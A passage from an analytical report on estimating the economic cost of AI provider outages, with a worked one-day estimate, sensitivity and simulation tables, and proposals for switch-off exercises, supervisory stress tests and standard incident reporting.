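The results are also a poor guide to an AI outage because they describe attacks that destroy systems or steal data. A firm that has to rebuild its systems will usually lose more than one that waits for a model to come back. Among routine incidents in the paper, network outages cost the 100 banks an average of only $7 million a year, less than malware or data breaches. The paper has no supplier category for AI models. The paper is also not an independent check on CyberCube's AWS estimate, because both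 used the same company's model.

### What carries over to AI

The method of assigning revenue at risk also works well for AI outages. For the bicycle shop, the analyst replaces the share of revenue from online orders with the 50% of revenue that the shop loses when its AI assistant fails. The estimated loss is $20,000 × 50% × 30%, or $3,000 a day. This matches the shop's accounts, while the direct loss formula gives only $2,500. The commercial formula may therefore be the better choice when firms know their revenue and variable costs.

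Estimates of AI outage losses can use recovery curves, but they need their own recovery times. The Lloyd's model assumes that companies take 2.7 days to return to normal after a three-hour cloud outage. If the same were true of an AI outage, more than 90% of the loss would come after service was restored. Most people who use a chatbot can start again at once. Software that has built up a queue of requests will take longer, and a firm whose agents stopped halfway through a task may have to check what they did. A regulator could record when each dependent product returns, as Moody's did.

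In the October outage, companies whose servers were already running could often carry on, because the cloud provider's main failure was in starting new ones. A product that calls an AI model lacks this protection because it needs the provider for every request, so its customers notice an outage within seconds.

Location is much less useful for estimating losses from AI outages than from cloud outages. A cloud customer normally chooses a region and keeps its data there, which makes an estimate for Dublin possible. An AI provider can move a customer's requests between data centres, and a bad update can stop service everywhere. The Lloyd's assumption that all regions fail together was too severe for 72 of the 74 cloud outages, but it may be more realistic for AI providers.

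Cloud modellers also know more about who the customers are. BitSight can often find a company's cloud host from public domain-name records, but these seldom show whose AI model a product uses. Using market shares instead could therefore cause a much larger error for AI than the 7% to 10% in the Lloyd's comparison.

AI use also changes faster. The 2018 Lloyd's model took its online shares from 2014 data, which was tolerable because factories and shops are slow to change how they take orders. Four-year-old data on AI use would date from 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. Even a map from last spring of which provider each product uses could be wrong for many products.

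Insured losses would be almost useless for estimating the cost of short AI outages such as those of 3 September 2026, which ended long before an eight-hour waiting period would have. Provider compensation is no better a measure. Cloud companies usually give customers credits worth a percentage of their fees, and if AI providers did the same, even a full refund for the bicycle shop's lost day would be about $20.

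## A worked estimate for a one-day outage

Suppose the largest AI provider in an economy close to the size of the US economy fails at the start of an ordinary weekday and stays down until the next morning. The economy produces $120 billion of value added each working day, or $30 trillion over a year of 250 working days.

The direct loss formula needs two changes for this estimate. Many firms use AI for only some of their work, so the dependent share, d, becomes the share of output made with AI multiplied by the share of that output that relies on the failed provider, including through suppliers. The impairment share, s, becomes the share that would be lost with no alternative multiplied by the fraction of that loss that failover doesn't prevent. The table shows the amount left after each step, in billions of dollars, for the three cases.

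| Step | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value added in one working day | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Share made with AI | 10% → 12 | 20% → 24 | 35% → 42 |
| Share of that relying on the failed provider | 30% → 3.6 | 45% → 10.8 | 60% → 25.2 |
| Impairment share before switching | 5% → 0.18 | 15% → 1.62 | 40% → 10.1 |
| Part not rescued by failover | 30% → 0.054 | 60% → 0.97 | 90% → 9.1 |
| Part not recaptured | 30% → 0.016 | 50% → 0.49 | 80% → 7.3 |

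The central loss of $0.49 billion is about 0.4% of the day's output. The high case is about 450 times the low one. All the percentages are illustrative. The central figure is close to Parametrix's estimate of $500–650 million for the AWS outage of October 2025, but this is not evidence that the percentages are right.

### Which inputs current evidence can replace

Nearly all the data on AI use counts the firms that use it, as the US figure of a quarter does, rather than the share of output made with it. The *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites a government survey from early 2025, which found that 16% of all British firms had adopted AI, and 21% of those in finance and real estate. The Bank of England and the FCA had found about 75% among the financial firms they surveyed in 2024. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that this had risen to 86% by October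 2026. If 86% of firms each used AI in a quarter of their work, the share of output made with AI would be about 21%, but nobody has measured how much of their work uses AI, so the 20% remains an assumption.

The estimate of the provider's share is a little more certain. If three providers account for more than 80% of deployments, as Trout and colleagues found, the largest must have at least 27%, so the low case of 30% is near the minimum. The high case could still be too low, because one product can rely on two providers at once, which means the providers' shares can add up to more than 100%.

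Evidence from past outages can replace the next two inputs together, because the ranges for each type of use already account for switching. The weights used below to average these ranges are assumptions.

| Type of use | Share of AI-made output | Output lost after switching |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting, searching and routine questions | 55% | 0–10% |
| Research and analysis | 20% | 5–20% |
| Writing software with coding agents | 10% | 15–50% |
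| Products that call the model but leave customers a simpler route | 10% | 10–70% |
| Autonomous agents | 5% | 40–100% |
| Weighted average | | 5.5–26.5% |

The new UK survey somewhat supports giving autonomous agents a small weight. Of the 105 firms that answered its detailed questions, 80% had deployed agents, but only 2% had deployed any with broad autonomy. DIGIT also reports that 16% used agents for automated customer communications.

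The midpoints of these ranges give an average loss of 16%, compared with 9% in the central case (15% × 60%). Using 16% raises the central estimate to $0.86 billion. The low and high cases become $0.06 billion and $5.3 billion, so the high case is about 90 times the low case, down from 450 times. Products and autonomous agents account for almost half of the new central loss but only 15% of the output. The loss ranges are for outages of a few hours, so they may be too low for a full day.

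The rest of the estimate uses the original inputs. A regulator needs to estimate failover as a separate step, because firms that switch easily in one outage may find no spare capacity in the next.

### Which input matters most

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their central values.

| Input | High ÷ low | Loss at the low value | Loss at the high value |
|---|---|---|---|
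| Impairment share before switching | 8.0 | $0.16 billion | $1.30 billion |
| Share made with AI | 3.5 | $0.24 billion | $0.85 billion |
| Part not rescued by failover | 3.0 | $0.24 billion | $0.73 billion |
| Part not recaptured | 2.7 | $0.29 billion | $0.78 billion |
| Share relying on the provider | 2.0 | $0.32 billion | $0.65 billion |

The five ratios multiply to about a 450-fold range, and the impairment share alone contributes a factor of eight. If the regulator knew the impairment share exactly, the range would narrow to about 56-fold. Knowing the provider's exact share would only halve the range, to about 225-fold.

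Most regulatory effort so far has instead gone into registers of who buys from whom. The ranking depends on how wide the analyst made each range. A regulator who thought hidden dependence could put the provider's share anywhere from 15% to 90% would get a factor of six from that input. Registers also reveal shared points of failure, which this table doesn't show. But even a perfect register would leave the loss very uncertain without a measure of how much work stops.

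### Why all the worst values rarely come together

If each input has a 5% chance of being at or above its high value, and the inputs are independent, the chance that all five are that high is 0.05⁵, or about one in 3.2 million. The high case multiplies all five high values, so it describes a far less likely outcome than any one of them.

Simulation gives a more realistic range. The analyst assigns each input a probability distribution, draws one value from each, multiplies them and repeats the process perhaps 100,000 times. Sorting the results gives a range that contains 90% of them. If some inputs rise and fall together, the analyst draws them with a correlation between 0, for unrelated inputs, and 1, for inputs that move exactly together.

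For this example, each input has a 90% chance of falling between its low and high values. The distributions are bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, where 5% to 10% is as big a step as 10% to 20%. A few draws exceed 100% and are set to 100%.

| Correlation between every pair of inputs | 90% range of the direct loss | High ÷ low | Chance of more than $7.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.08–1.5 billion | 19 | 0.03% |
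| 0.5 | $0.03–3.7 billion | about 120 | 2% |
| 1 | $0.016–7.3 billion | about 450 | 5% |

So the 450-fold range is right only if the inputs are all low together or all high together. The median is $0.34 billion in all three rows. It is below the central case because the central loss is 30 times the low one, while the high loss is 15 times the central one. Correlation also raises the average loss, from about $0.5 billion with unrelated inputs to about $0.9 billion at a correlation of 0.5. All of these probabilities assume that the outage has happened.

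Simulation confirms the ranking of the inputs. When the inputs are uncorrelated, knowing the impairment share exactly cuts the range from 19-fold to about eightfold, while knowing the provider's share exactly cuts it only to 17-fold.

The correlation is itself a guess, and it is often better to model its cause. For example, the share of traffic that failover can rescue depends on the failed provider's market share. With the 15% of spare capacity in the earlier three-provider example, rivals could absorb 35% of the failed provider's traffic if it had 30% of the market, 18% if it had 45%, and 10% if it had 60%. A simulation that draws the market share and the rescued share separately will sometimes combine a very large provider with a large rescued share, which can't happen. Calculating the second from the first avoids this. It also raises the central loss to $0.66 billion, because the central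 case had assumed that failover would rescue 40% of the loss.

Members of the Bank of England's AI Consortium, a group of firms and officials, also raised the concern that concentrated computing capacity could limit firms' response when a widely used AI service fails, according to the February edition of the *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026).

Agents may link two other inputs, the impairment share and the part not rescued. *BoE publishes summary of AI roundtables* (Financial Institutions News, 2026) reports that some participants in the Bank's industry roundtables thought providers could become harder to replace as models become embedded in systems of agents. Work done by agents already has the highest impairment share, so the part not rescued could rise along with it. But a firm that would lose most of its output without a model also has the strongest reason to pay for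 a tested backup, which would reduce the part not rescued. Evidence from individual firms could show which effect is larger.

### Adding the indirect loss

In the three-industry economy, lost demand passed to suppliers added 37% to an initial loss in digital services. Lost supply passed to customers added 99%, and a total bottleneck added 600%. These percentages are based on gross output, while the $0.49 billion is value added, so they need converting before they can be applied to it.

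The initial fall of 10 in digital services' output directly reduces value added by 7.5. When lost demand passes to suppliers, the total loss of value added is 10, so the indirect loss is 2.5, or 33% of the direct loss. In the bottleneck case, the total is 43.5 and the indirect loss is 36, or 480% of the direct loss.

| Rule for spreading the loss | Added in gross output | Added in value added | Total for the central case |
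|---|---|---|---|
| Lost demand passes to suppliers | 37% | 33% | $0.65 billion |
| Lost supply passes to customers | 99% | 84% | $0.90 billion |
| Total bottleneck | 600% | 480% | $2.8 billion |

Forgetting the conversion would give an estimate of $3.4 billion for the bottleneck. The 84% also depends on the assumption that customers lose income when their inputs fail.

Double counting is the larger danger. The 45% of AI-made output that relies on the provider already includes firms that reach it through a supplier's product. Suppose those hidden dependents account for 15 of the 45 percentage points. Their loss is a third of the total, or $0.16 billion, and the supply rule then adds the same kind of loss again. There are two consistent ways to do the sum:

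- Count hidden dependents in the direct loss and add only the suppliers' lost demand. This gives $0.49 billion × 1.33, or $0.65 billion.
- Count only firms with their own account and let the supply rule find the rest. This gives $0.32 billion × 1.84, or $0.60 billion.

Mixing the two gives $0.90 billion, which is about 40% to 50% too high. The first way is better where supplier records exist.

The percentages also assume that the whole initial loss falls on digital services. In the earlier example, the initial loss was spread over all three industries and the additions in gross output were 50% and 67%, so the choice between the demand and supply rules mattered much less.

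The bottleneck produces an implausible total in the high case. It puts the loss at $42 billion, or 35% of the day's output, but only $25 billion of output relies on the provider. At least $17 billion of work with no link to the failed model would have to stop on the same day. Even the 33% is high for a one-day outage, since few orders change that quickly. It makes sense to leave the bottleneck out and show the other indirect losses separately from the direct loss.

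### One hour and two weeks

Dividing the one-day loss by eight gives $61 million for a single working hour, which is probably far too high. The economy produces $15 billion in that hour, and $1.35 billion of it relies on the provider. Most people have other work they can do for an hour, so the impairment share might be 5%. Few firms switch providers in time, so 90% of the loss remains, but workers make up most of that later and perhaps 20% is never recovered. The loss is then $12 million. These inputs are illustrative, like the others, and an hour at the busiest time for online orders would cost more.

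In a two-week outage, the impairment share rises as prepared work runs out, but failover improves as firms get new accounts approved and adapt their software.

| Working days | Impairment share before switching | Part not rescued | Lost per day before recapture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 60% | $0.97 billion |
| 2–3 | 30% | 50% | $1.62 billion |
| 4–5 | 35% | 35% | $1.32 billion |
| 6–10 | 35% | 15% | $0.57 billion |

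The ten working days add up to $9.7 billion. Firms can make up little of such a long interruption, so suppose that they never recover 80% of this amount. The loss is then $7.8 billion, or 16 times the one-day figure. Multiplying the one-day loss by ten would give $4.9 billion, while applying the daily rate from the second and third days to the whole period would give $13 billion.

The outcome in the second week depends on spare capacity. Avoiding 85% of the loss would require moving at least 85% of the failed provider's traffic to its rivals, which would then have to carry about 70% more than usual. If they could never absorb more than 18% of that traffic, the loss would be about $23 billion. The actual loss would probably fall between these two estimates, because some customers can run downloadable models on other machines, and the companies that rent chips to the failed provider may be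 able to rent them to somebody else. Both would take time to arrange. Two weeks is also long enough for orders to suppliers to fall, so this estimate should include the 33% for lost demand.

### Planned switch-off exercises

The best way to measure the impairment share is to turn the model off on purpose. In each volunteer firm, the organisers could randomly divide similar teams into three groups. On a working day not announced to staff in advance, one group would work as usual, another would lose all AI models, and the third would lose only its main provider and could switch to another.

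Suppose the normal teams produce 100 units, the teams with no model produce 82, and the teams allowed to switch produce 90. The impairment share before switching is 18%. Switching still leaves 10 of those 18 units lost, so the part not rescued is 56%. If the teams that switched make up 4 of those 10 units over the next two weeks, the part not recaptured is 60%. This one exercise measures three of the five inputs.

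A random sample of only 100 firms would estimate the average impairment share to within about 5 percentage points, if firms' shares typically differ from the average by 25 points. A result of 15% would then mean a share between 10% and 20%, with the high end twice the low end instead of eight times, and the simulated range would fall from 19-fold to about ninefold.

A test that relies on volunteers may underestimate losses, because a firm that agrees to lose its AI for a day is probably better prepared than one that refuses. METR had difficulty finding developers willing to work without AI, which suggests that many firms would refuse. The regulator could pay firms to take part, or start with shorter tests and check whether the reluctant firms that eventually join lose more. Work where a stoppage could hurt someone, such as hospital triage, needs a simulation instead.

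Separate tests also miss the shared capacity limit. To find it, many firms would have to switch to their backup providers in the same hour, after agreeing with those providers to stop the test before other customers suffer. Firms already run joint tests of other systems. For example, SIFMA, a trade group for the US securities industry, coordinated one in October 2026, according to Traders Magazine's *SIFMA Conducts Successful Industry-Wide Business Continuity Test* (2026).

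### Supervisory scenarios

Supervisors can ask firms to work through a hypothetical failure. The Bank of England's Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST) is the most useful model. In the 2024 test, providers and users of wholesale financial services modelled the effects of disruption scenarios, supplied data and discussed their responses at workshops. The current test, launched in April 2026, covers disruption to a cloud provider and other third parties. The Bank will publish its findings in summer 2027.

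Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank's next stress test will include advanced AI. The Bank also planned an exercise in December 2026 on how authorities would coordinate during several simultaneous AI-related incidents. In October, an industry group had simulated disruption at a global cloud company.

The AI part of this work mainly concerns attackers who use AI to break into financial firms, so it may not help much with outage losses. The same is true of the G7's plans. Sellers (2026), in *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm*, reports that finance ministers have approved "tabletop" drills, in which officials talk through an attack. A bank can be well defended against AI-assisted hackers and still have no way to answer customers when its own model is down. The cloud scenario is closer to an AI outage, and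 the Bank could adapt it by specifying which models fail, at what hour and for how long, and how much capacity rival providers have left.

The Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report* describes a scenario in which large firms defend themselves well, but a compromise or precautionary shutdown at a shared supplier disrupts several of them at once. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee expects future tests to give more weight to such simultaneous failures. It also warns that faster patching will cause more errors. This risk applies to AI providers too, since a rushed security fix can take a service down without any attack.

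At the AI Consortium's June meeting, members cautioned against trying to predict specific outcomes and preferred wargaming, or simulation-based exercises that look for ways a system could fail. Their discussion, recorded in the June edition of the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), was about how AI could speed up contagion between firms, which could begin within minutes of a provider's outage. Their case is strong for cascades, where one missing link can change the whole result, but weaker for the share of a day's work that stops, which firms can measure. The two methods also complement each other. A wargame might reveal that every bank's backup runs in the same data centre, and the loss model could then estimate the cost.

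The Bank's tests are limited as evidence for a whole economy because participation is voluntary, only important financial firms take part, and those firms report what they expect to happen. Other regulators would need to run similar tests for retailers, hospitals and software companies. The Bank invites unregulated institutions as observers and advisers, so AI providers could join without waiting for the Treasury to designate them.

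### Standard incident reports and data agreements

Real outages provide evidence for loss estimates, but only if somebody records them consistently. The two published lengths of OpenAI's outage on 3 September 2026 differ enough to change a loss estimate almost fourfold. At the June meeting, Consortium members suggested more standardised reporting of AI incidents so that firms could learn from each other's failures. A standard outage report could have two parts.

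The provider would report the share of requests that failed in each five-minute period, by product and country. It would also report the cause, any outside company involved and when queued requests cleared. An outage would begin when failures passed a fixed level, such as 5% of requests, and end when they had stayed below it for half an hour, so its recorded length would not depend on when someone updated a status page.

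A sample of customers would report their output during the outage and in the same hours of the previous four weeks. They would also report which backup they used and the share of work it handled. Two weeks later, they would report how much of the lost output they had made up. Firms that lost nothing have to reply too, because the survey will overstate the impairment share if only affected firms respond.

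Regulators should agree on access to data before an outage, because afterwards a provider facing compensation claims has a reason to share as little as possible, and the logs needed for a baseline may be gone. An agreement could require the provider to keep at least eight weeks of hourly totals by industry and country and to deliver them within two days of a serious failure. Rival providers would supply the same totals, which would show how much traffic moved to them and how much they turned away. Payment companies could add hourly sales by type of shop, and nobody would need to share the content of anyone's requests.

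### Publishing the result

A published estimate should open with the event, the country, the length of the outage and the type of loss, because cloud estimates that left one of these unclear are now almost impossible to compare. For the example, the first lines might read:

The middle estimate is that the economy would directly lose $340 million of value added if the largest AI provider failed for one ordinary working day. There is about a 90% chance that the loss would be between $30 million and $3.7 billion, assuming the inputs are moderately correlated. Lost orders at suppliers could increase the direct loss by up to a third.

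Below that, a table should give each input's low, middle and high values, its date, and whether it was measured, reported by firms or assumed. In this example, every input is assumed. The regulator should publish the code, so that someone who thinks the impairment share is 30% can rerun the estimate with that value. It should round the totals, since none of the inputs is precise enough to support a figure like $486 million. It should keep customer names and maps of shared data centres confidential.

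After a real outage, the regulator could publish a first estimate within two days, a second when firms have reported how much lost output they later recovered, and a final one when quarterly accounts are available. The earlier versions should stay online unchanged so that anyone can compare them with the final figure. If the final loss falls outside the 90% range in five of the first ten outages, the ranges are too narrow.
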